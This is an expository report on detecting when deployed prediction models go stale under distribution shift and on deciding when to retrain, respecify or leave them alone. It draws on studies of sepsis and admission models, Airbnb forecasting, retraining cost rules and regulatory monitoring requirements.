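A company can also measure how often the deployed model disagrees with a shadow, a small model that the company retrains often. It can do this without knowing the outcomes for the current examples. When the old booking model forecasts 667 and a shadow forecasts 1,000, the company can see the gap 30 days before it knows the final count.

Comparing the deployed model with a small shadow model trained on recent outcomes shows how much a changed relation matters for today's inputs. It doesn't remove the delay in discovering the change, because those outcomes arrive late. The comparison also needs a baseline from a period when the deployed model was known to work, since a small model will disagree with a large one to some extent anyway.

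Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid training a second model. Their method, D3M, gives the deployed model a last layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input, and then works as follows:

1. On batches of held-out data from the original period, it draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions.
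2. It does the same for each new batch without outcomes.
3. It raises an alarm if the new rate is above, say, the 95th percentile of the original ones.

The method doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps where privacy rules restrict access to patient records. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on heart-disease data, hospital records and two sets of images, and report few false alarms when a shift was harmless.

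D3M draws all its alternatives from the same old model. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same and only their relation to the outcomes changes, the disagreement rate will also keep the same distribution. D3M would then raise an alarm no more often than by chance, however bad the predictions had become. The guarantees of such methods therefore depend on assumptions about the kind of shift.

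### Reproducing the shift on old data

A third approach recreates the current conditions on old examples with known outcomes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the same shift can have two different causes. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening drops. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a program may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, in which case the users haven't changed.

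Existing methods assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to old examples that resemble current ones, which suits a real change in behaviour. Optimal transport matches current examples to old ones and borrows the old outcomes, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 for a subscriber model:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
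|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong method was worse than doing nothing, and when both causes were present, so was choosing either.

Leest and colleagues handle data faults and changes in the customer base separately. If the company's logs show that 60% of ages are missing, for example, their program deletes ages from the old examples at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old examples to match today's customers, using only inputs that the fault hasn't affected, runs the deployed model on the result, and scores it against the known outcomes. Repeating the test without one of the faults estimates how much repairing it would help.

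The tests used 12 benchmark datasets and records of subscribers, taxi trips and loans, with six kinds of simulated fault. When subscriber data went missing, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 13.5 percentage points when assuming no change, 4.9 with importance weighting, and 3.0 with the combined method. The combined method was usually the best, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for F1 on loans with missing data.

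The researchers introduced five faults during a 12-week demonstration with the subscriber model, in which outcomes arrived after 37 days. In week 6, a failure to match user profiles affected many customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the system recorded payment types did more harm. By week 12, the listening data were badly out of date, yet restoring them would have lowered F1.

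The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the proportion of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. This deterioration was in the real data, not one of the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. The method assumes that people with the same unaffected inputs still behave as they used to, so it can't reproduce a change in behaviour that those inputs don't reflect. The experiments also mostly assumed that someone had already identified every fault. The method is better at ruling out data faults than at detecting that the patterns a model learned are outdated.

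### A sepsis model that fell to near chance

Hospitals have provided some of the clearest cases. MIT News reports on a months-long investigation by MIT researchers and journalists at STAT into how shifts in patient data affect widely used medical algorithms. The technical part is by Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*. They had no access to the commercial models that Epic and Dascena sell for predicting sepsis, so they built their own from the companies' published lists of inputs. They trained these on intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston from 2008–2010 and left them unchanged. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance) for their neural networks:

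| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's list (mostly vital signs) | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 from one standard set of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10. The model had never seen the new codes, so it could no longer use patients' recorded chronic illnesses. Those inputs had added very little to its predictions anyway. When Yang and colleagues split patients from all years at random, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them.

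A simple comparison of inputs would have worked well here. Counting the patients with each diagnosis code should have shown within days that the old codes were disappearing, long before anyone had enough outcomes to measure the AUC.

The remaining decline is harder to explain. Doctors began taking fewer samples for laboratory cultures early in a patient's stay. Since the study's definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12, so what the model was supposed to predict had also changed. Without a reference model trained on 2017–2019 patients, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 0.716 to 0.671 was due to staleness. The results also don't show how the commercial products performed, or what regular retraining would have done.

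*Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital turned off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because it was producing so many false alarms. Fever is related to sepsis differently in patients with COVID-19 than in most of the patients the model had learned from. The number of alerts is useful to monitor because it is available immediately, although a rise could also mean that more patients really have sepsis.

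### Good rankings, bad forecasts

Williams and colleagues studied a model that predicts, when a patient arrives at an emergency department in Western Australia, whether the hospital will admit them. They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, both frozen and with regular retraining:

| Average for 2018–2023 | Frozen | Retrained every six months |
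|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Error in beds needed per day | 7.4 | 4.0 |

On the 2016–2017 data, the frozen model's calibration error had risen from 0.012 to 0.047, even though its AUROC (0.860) and Brier score (0.129) seemed to have improved. For planning beds, calibration matters more than ranking because the hospital adds up the probabilities of everyone in the department. With about 208 arrivals per day, probabilities that are all four percentage points too high make the forecast about eight beds too high.

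Retraining would have avoided about 3.4 of the 7.4 beds, which is the part of the problem due to staleness. This estimate may be too low, because the retrained model kept all the old data and so may have responded too little to recent changes. Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six.

Monitoring the inputs would have been a poor way to tell when the frozen model started to fail. The stability index for the mix of presenting complaints was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, so an alarm set at that level would have been on almost all the time, including in the early quarters when the frozen model was still doing about as well as the retrained ones.

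Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite a study that found the same pattern in seven models for predicting kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the real rates. One cause was a change in how common kidney injury was. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* also lists this kind of change as one of the two main causes of drift, along with changes in the patients themselves.

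### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out post-market monitoring. They must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on each AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

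In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make to a model, how it will make and test them, and what risks they involve. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This removes one obstacle to updating an old model, but the plan is optional and doesn't oblige the manufacturer to retrain.

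Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plans require a measure of how outdated a model is, such as a comparison with a freshly trained one. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. It adds that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor models routinely.

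## When is it worth refitting, redesigning or leaving a model alone?

A monitor can show that forecasts have got worse, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. The usual answer is to retrain the model. Katz, in *How we knew COVID was over*, explains that Airbnb's forecasters now treat this as a choice between three actions:

- **Refit:** keep the model's structure and estimate its parameters again from newer data.
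- **Respecify:** change the structure itself, for example by adding an input or dropping an assumption.
- **Hold:** leave the model alone.

Refitting takes the least work of any way to change a model, but someone has to check and release the new version, and unusual recent data can make a good model worse. Few teams consider each time whether to refit, redesign or leave the model alone. Most refit every month or quarter out of habit, whether or not the model needs new parameters.

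### What went wrong at Airbnb

During the worst of the pandemic, the timing of cancellations shifted in an unprecedented way, and one of Airbnb's models learned the new pattern. Guests' behaviour later returned to normal, but this single assumption overstayed through repeated refits that kept the model's parameters up to date and appeared sound. The team found it only after the forecasts had erred in the same direction for a long time, and removed it by respecifying the model.

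Suppose a model has a 10% last-week cancellation rate built into its structure, and refitting updates only the estimated number of bookings. If the true cancellation rate has gone back to 4%, a date with 1,000 bookings will have 960 stays, but the model will forecast 900. The forecast will stay about 6% too low after every refit, even though the bookings estimate is correct.

In another case, the team refitted a model too early. A large event gave one market an unusually strong quarter, and the team updated the model without waiting for the next scheduled refit. The refitted model projected similar strength into later quarters, so its next two forecasts were too high. It recovered once the event dropped out of the training data. Katz argues that the team should have waited, because a scheduled refit would also have included some ordinary quarters after the event.

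When a swing in exchange rates disrupted a forecast for a couple of months, the team first considered building a new model. Instead, they kept the existing model and widened its priors, the ranges of parameter values assumed plausible before the data are considered, and the shock passed.

The clearest case for a new structure came from Airbnb's forecasts during the recovery after 2020. For markets with little data, the forecasts relied partly on data from markets with longer histories, on the assumption that similar destinations behave alike. Then some markets recovered quickly while others stayed flat. Suppose one market is back at 100 bookings a day and another is stuck at 40, and the model moves each estimate halfway towards their average of 70. It forecasts 85 and 55, and refitting on newer data won't fix these errors while the halfway rule stays. At Airbnb, refitting alone left the error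 at about three times its level before the shock, and the estimates swung from quarter to quarter.

The team changed which markets the model borrows from. Katz's *When history fails you, borrow from geography* describes how the team came to use data from markets that reopened early to forecast similar ones that reopened later. The time between booking and travel shortened first in Europe, in February 2020, and four to six weeks later in North America. When vaccines arrived, North America recovered first, in December 2020, two or three months ahead of Europe. The model gives more weight to markets with similar travellers and accommodation, and relies less on borrowed information as a market's own bookings come in.

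On recovery data that the team held out for testing, the new structure had a little under half the error of the refitted model, but still nearly one and a half times the original error. Katz describes the result as within a couple of percentage points of the original error, which is consistent if that error was only a few percent.

All of these figures come from the company, and outsiders can't check them. The chart that illustrates the early refit uses synthetic data. No one knows how the forecasts would have turned out if the team had acted differently in the other cases.

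Katz's rule is to leave the model alone if its error is within the normal range, redesign it if the errors are one-sided and getting worse, and otherwise refit it. But one-sided errors don't prove that the model's structure is wrong. The frozen booking model always forecasts too low after travellers start booking later, and refitting it on current data fixes the problem completely. A safer test is to refit an unreleased copy on recent data only and check whether its errors on later data are still one-sided.

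### How far behind is the frozen model?

Before deciding whether to refit, a company needs some idea of how much the frozen model has missed. Katz calls this learning debt and measures it for Bayesian models, which use a probability for each possible value of a parameter instead of a single estimate. The probabilities after the model has been updated on the data are called its posterior.

Learning debt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior of a continuously updated reference model to that of the frozen one. If *r* is the reference model's probability for a value and *f* the frozen model's, then

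learning debt = Σ *r* ln(*r*/*f*), summed over the possible values.

Suppose the booking share can only be 60% or 40%. The frozen model gives these values probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference model, which has seen recent bookings, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The debt is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives 1.15. Putting the reference model first gives most weight to the values that current evidence supports.

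Debt can also grow when the true share stays the same. Suppose the share remains at 60%, and the frozen posterior is a bell curve centred there with a standard deviation of 2 points. New data shrink the reference model's standard deviation to 1 point, while both models still expect a share of 60%. The debt is now 0.32, the same as if the share had moved by 1.6 points and both curves had kept their original width.

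Katz therefore adjusts the debt for the model's age. The method simulates deployments in which the data don't change and records the average square root of the debt at each age. It then subtracts that average from the square root of the real debt and divides the result by a standard deviation. A model frozen for 50 weeks triggers retraining only if its debt is high for that age.

### When does retraining pay for itself?

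Let *p* be the probability that the data have shifted. Retraining costs *N* if they haven't shifted and *R* if they have, and leaving a stale model in place costs *B*. On average, retraining costs (1 − *p*)*N* + *pR* and waiting costs *pB*. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *B* − *R*).

Suppose an unnecessary retrain costs $1,000 and staleness costs $2,000. The version of the rule in Katz's magazine article, *p* > *N*/*B*, gives a threshold of 1/2. The formula reduces to this rule if the company pays the $1,000 whether or not the data have shifted, so that *R* = *N*. The research paper gives 1/3 for the same amounts because it counts only the loss compared with the best available choice. After a shift, that choice is to retrain, so *R* = 0.

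If the probability of a shift is 40%, a company using the magazine's rule compares $1,000 for retraining with $800 for waiting, and waits. Under the paper's rule, it compares $600 with $800, and retrains. The rules disagree only because the magazine treats the $2,000 as the full cost of a stale model, while the paper treats it as the cost on top of a retrain, which makes the full cost $3,000. With *B* = $3,000, the magazine's rule also gives a threshold of 1/3. A company can use either rule, but has to be clear about whether it has already subtracted the cost of a retrain from its estimate of the cost of staleness.

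The decision also depends on how long the model would otherwise stay stale. In the magazine article's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model costs $500 a day, so if the data has certainly shifted, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the probability of a shift is only 25%, the break-even point is eight days.

The paper also has a rule that accounts for how bad the staleness is, under which a team retrains when the expected loss from waiting one more period is greater than the cost of retraining. This can go badly wrong when losses are small but lasting. If a stale model costs $200 a week and retraining costs $1,000, the weekly comparison never favours retraining, and after a year the company has lost $10,400. Katz acknowledges that a full solution would also consider later periods. Such a solution could sometimes favour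 waiting, because another week brings more evidence about whether the shift is real and more new data to train on.

### Does a debt threshold beat a calendar?

Katz tested learning debt on simulated data from a simple regression model. Each run had 200 periods, and the data could change abruptly, drift gradually or become noisier. Combining these three kinds of change with four rates of change and six retraining costs gave 72 cells. A policy's total cost was what it spent on retraining plus the accuracy it lost compared with the reference model.

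The best debt policy retrained whenever the age-adjusted debt passed a tuned threshold. Its cost was lower than that of a tuned calendar schedule in all 72 cells, by an average of 32%. In 58 cells it also beat a tuned CUSUM alarm that monitored the accuracy gap between the two models, but the average saving over CUSUM was only 2.5%.

That narrow lead depends on the cost of retraining. Katz set retraining costs as multiples of a typical loss from staleness, taken as the 75th percentile. Using the median instead cut those costs to about a sixth. The debt threshold then beat CUSUM in only 26 of the 72 cells and cost 5% more on average. Its wins against the calendar also fell, to 48. With the mean, which raised retraining costs, it again beat the calendar in all 72 cells and beat CUSUM in 63.

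The calendar schedule may have been a weak baseline. In runs where the data never changed, it retrained the model 47 times on average, at a cost of 2.77 units, compared with 0.88 for never retraining. A schedule with long gaps between retrainings would have come close to 0.88, so this one seems to have been set for data that change. The debt threshold retrained the model 1.4 times, at a cost of 0.57, about the same as CUSUM.

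Two other debt policies used the one-period rule, retraining only when the expected loss in the next period exceeded the retraining cost. One beat CUSUM in six of the 72 cells and the other in two. Katz concludes that a simple threshold can be better than a more complicated estimate of the loss, but the two policies may also have done poorly because the one-period rule ignores later losses.

The simulation also gave the debt policies an exact reference posterior for free, whereas a real company has to pay for a shadow model and can only approximate the debt.

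In the Airbnb payment-policy case, the paper sets a penalty of 1/3 of a unit for each stale week and 2/3 for each unnecessary retrain. Over two years, the total penalty was 9.33 units for the twice-yearly calendar and 3.33 for the debt rule. Most of the difference came from the debt rule's 16 fewer stale weeks. The debt rule still produced a false alarm, triggering a retrain in June 2023 when there was no known shock.

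### Counting the mistakes that users would meet

A model can be badly out of date on queries its users never make. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, retraining will do little for these customers.

Their staleness cost gives more weight to mistakes on examples that resemble the users' queries. For a query *q* and *n* new examples with known outcomes, the cost is

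(1/*n*) Σ similarity(*q*, *x*ᵢ) × loss on example *i*.

They add this up over all the queries, then subtract the same sum calculated on the model's training data. The subtraction matters when users start asking harder questions but the data haven't changed, since retraining wouldn't help in that case.

Suppose half of the examples are studios and half are mansions, and similarity is 1 for the same type and 0 otherwise. The model's error rate has risen from 10% to 40% for studios but is still 10% for mansions. The staleness cost is zero for 100 queries about mansions and 100 × 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 15 for 100 queries about studios. If the firm counts a retrain as equivalent to ten mistakes, it should retrain only for the customers who ask about studios.

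However, the model would make 30 extra mistakes about studios, not 15. The formula divides by the number of all examples instead of the number of similar ones. If studios made up only 2% of the data, the formula would give 0.6, although 100 studio queries would still produce 30 extra mistakes. Dividing by the total similarity would correct this.

Staleness in this method also doesn't depend on a reference model. If studio prices had become so erratic that no model could do better than 40%, staleness would still be 15 and retraining would achieve nothing. The method also subtracts the model's errors on its own training data, where the random forests in the main experiments would typically make very few mistakes, so staleness can be above zero even if nothing has changed.

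Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used early data to choose a threshold for the staleness cost, then applied it to later data. They compared its total cost, retraining included, with that of the best possible schedule in hindsight. This table shows how far above that minimum each policy was on three real datasets:

| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
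| Tuned fixed schedule | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Retrain after ADWIN alarms | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |

The fixed schedule did as well as the threshold for flight delays, but for electricity prices it did much worse than the threshold and worse even than never retraining. Drift alarms did badly on cost partly because the detector did not take retraining cost into account. The comparison also favours the threshold, because it measures cost with the same formula that the threshold uses.

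On average, retraining after ADWIN alarms gave higher accuracy than the paper's tuned threshold on all three datasets, including 80% against 66% for forest cover. These results don't support the summary's claim that the method was more accurate than drift detectors on real data while retraining less often. The threshold saved money on forest cover and electricity by retraining much less, but for flight delays it retrained slightly more often than ADWIN.

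They also tested a rule that compares the current batch's staleness cost with the full cost of retraining, much like Katz's one-period rule. On an artificial dataset with gradual drift, this rule's cost was 185% above the minimum, compared with 46% for the tuned threshold. On the real datasets, the two had similar costs.

### How often should the model form change?

Choosing a new model form takes more work than refitting. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* defines specification debt as −ln π, where π is the probability of the deployed form, given the data and a fixed list of candidate forms. If π is 75%, the debt is 0.29.

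Whether to act depends on the costs again. Let *q* be the probability that the form is wrong in a way that matters, *K* the number of periods ahead to consider, *c*_B the loss per period from keeping it, and *c*_R the cost of changing it. Changing the form is worthwhile when

*qKc*_B > *c*_R.

If a wrong form costs $500 a month for 12 months and changing it costs $1,500, the change is worth making only if *q* is over 25%. When every other form on the list would make a real difference to the forecasts, *q* is 1 − π, so the company should act once the debt passes 0.29. Otherwise *q* is smaller, and a debt above 0.29 justifies only a closer look.

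A fixed schedule is a special case of this rule. If the debt always starts at 0.05 after a change of form and rises by 0.04 a month, it always passes the limit after six months, so a company can simply review the form twice a year. The reason to watch each model separately is that some deteriorate faster than others.

*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* tested whether such watching pays, in a version dated August 2026, on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. The models were all types of exponential smoothing, which bases forecasts on past values and gives recent ones more weight. The forms differ in how they handle trends and seasons. Every policy refitted the parameters each month for 36 months, and only the search for a better form varied. These are the results for forecasts up to three months ahead, compared with searching every month:

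| When the model form can change | Error | Computing time | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 100.00% | 100% | 36 |
| Every 4 months | 100.00% | 28% | 9 |
| Every 8 months | 100.06% | 17% | 5 |
| Every 8 months, or sooner after a trigger | 100.22% | 28% | 5.1 |
| Never | 100.87% | 6% | 1 |

Even a model that kept its original form for three years had an error less than 1% higher. Because changing the form offered so little gain, a fixed schedule that used few resources was hard to beat.

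The trigger in the table held back the latest 12 months of data and checked whether another form would have forecast them much better. It did slightly worse than the plain eight-month schedule at three months ahead, but better on longer forecasts, where a wrong trend has more time to build up. For forecasts up to 18 months ahead, its error was 0.4% lower than the schedule's on the 38,134 series that were long enough. This was the best result for any trigger, and it took about 70% more computing time. The trigger settings were chosen using the same series, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

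A tracking signal seemed to do better than the eight-month schedule on three-month forecasts, but it led to nine searches per series instead of five. It had no advantage at any forecast length over a four-month schedule, which also makes nine searches. Specification debt itself was a poor trigger. In simulated series with changing patterns, a version based on how well each form fitted past data had a correlation of only 0.03 with later errors, compared with 0.34 for the gap in error on held-back data.

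In the study's other simulations, a fixed schedule was not always enough. After a permanent jump in the level of a series, searching for a new form every month was best. When 3% of the values were outliers, searching only when a trigger fired, which was rare, gave an error 11% lower than searching monthly, because a search on data with outliers tends to pick a bad form. After a six-month burst, never changing the form was best. These results fit Airbnb's experience of refitting after a one-off event, although the simulations varied the search for a new form and not the refitting.

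The eight-month schedule worked better than the trigger when the pattern changed at exactly regular intervals, but the trigger was clearly better when the intervals were very irregular.

A theoretical result helps explain why refitting on a fixed schedule does well on stable series. Nguyen (2026), in *Prescribed Bayesian Efficiency under Lifetime Adjustment Costs*, considers a forecaster who learns from every observation but incurs a penalty for changing the published forecast. For example, someone who initially thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely would forecast a 1/2 chance of heads, then 2/3 after seeing one head. Keeping the old forecast adds (1/6)² = 1/36 to the expected squared error, while changing it incurs the penalty. Under certain conditions, if the process behind the data never changes, revising at times fixed in advance can achieve any combination of long-run error growth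 and finite total penalty that flexible timing can. Flexible timing is therefore mainly useful when the process changes at unpredictable times.

### What the update studies leave out

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*. They compared policies on large sets of monthly and daily series, from updating the model completely at every review to never updating it. Intermediate policies, such as re-estimating some parameters but keeping the model form, were about as accurate as complete updates or better, and required much less computation.

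Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that ten machine-learning models also kept their accuracy with less frequent retraining. The data were daily sales of Walmart products and weekly sales from online shops, and each model learned from thousands of products at once.

These studies are consistent with Airbnb's account of the pandemic recovery. They average over thousands of series, most of which probably had no comparable shock, and Zanotti limits the conclusion to cases where the process behind the data stays fairly stable. The 47,982-series study also restricted model selection to a fixed list of forms. Airbnb's forecasters had to invent a new way to share information across markets, which no search through their existing models would have found.

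The staleness-cost results are another reason not to apply the averages to every model, since a fixed schedule worked well for flight delays but not for electricity prices. A company can test whether a schedule is enough by replaying its past data with several schedules and triggers, counting the cost of each retrain.

### When stable forecasts are worth having

Each update can change a forecast that people have already acted on. A shop may have ordered stock, or a hotel may have hired staff, and changing those plans costs money. Repeated changes can also make people stop trusting the forecasts.

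Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, show this with a simulated seller of a perishable product. The seller orders three periods ahead and can revise the order twice, but late additions and cancellations cost extra. Average demand is about 20 units. One forecaster's average forecasts might be 24, then 22, then 21, while another's are 24, 18 and 21. The two are equally far from average demand at each stage, so they would get the same accuracy score.

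The seller earned more with the steadier forecasts. With a low profit margin, the seller made an average of 64.96 per period with them and 63.61 with the jumpy ones, a difference of 2%. With a high margin, the difference was 0.8%. If the seller waited until the last moment to order, profit was the same with both forecasters, but lower because late orders cost more. Stability therefore has value of its own when people have to commit early and pay to change their decisions.

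But it doesn't prove that a forecaster is good. The steady forecasts in this example approach the truth from one side, so each revision is too small. In the error-on-revision test, that is the sign of rigidity. The jumpy forecasts overshoot. A seller who noticed either pattern could correct for it and do better than with the raw forecasts.

Updating less often can make forecasts steadier, but not for every model. In the 47,982-series study, successive forecasts changed 5–8% less under every policy with fewer searches than under monthly searching. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, reports that less frequent retraining usually left forecasts as stable or more stable. But Van Belle and colleagues mention that in Spiliotis and Petropoulos's study, forecasts from LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, became slightly less stable with fewer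 updates. LightGBM's forecasts can jump when an input crosses a threshold in its trees, even if the input has barely changed.

A company can also keep updating the model but smooth the published forecast. One method that Van Belle and colleagues describe takes a weighted average of the new forecast and the previous one for the same date. A small weight on the old forecast can improve both accuracy and stability, because averaging removes some noise. But after a real change, it delays the correction. If the old booking forecast was 667 and the retrained model correctly predicts 1,000, a 30% weight on the old forecast produces a forecast of 900, which is 10% too low.
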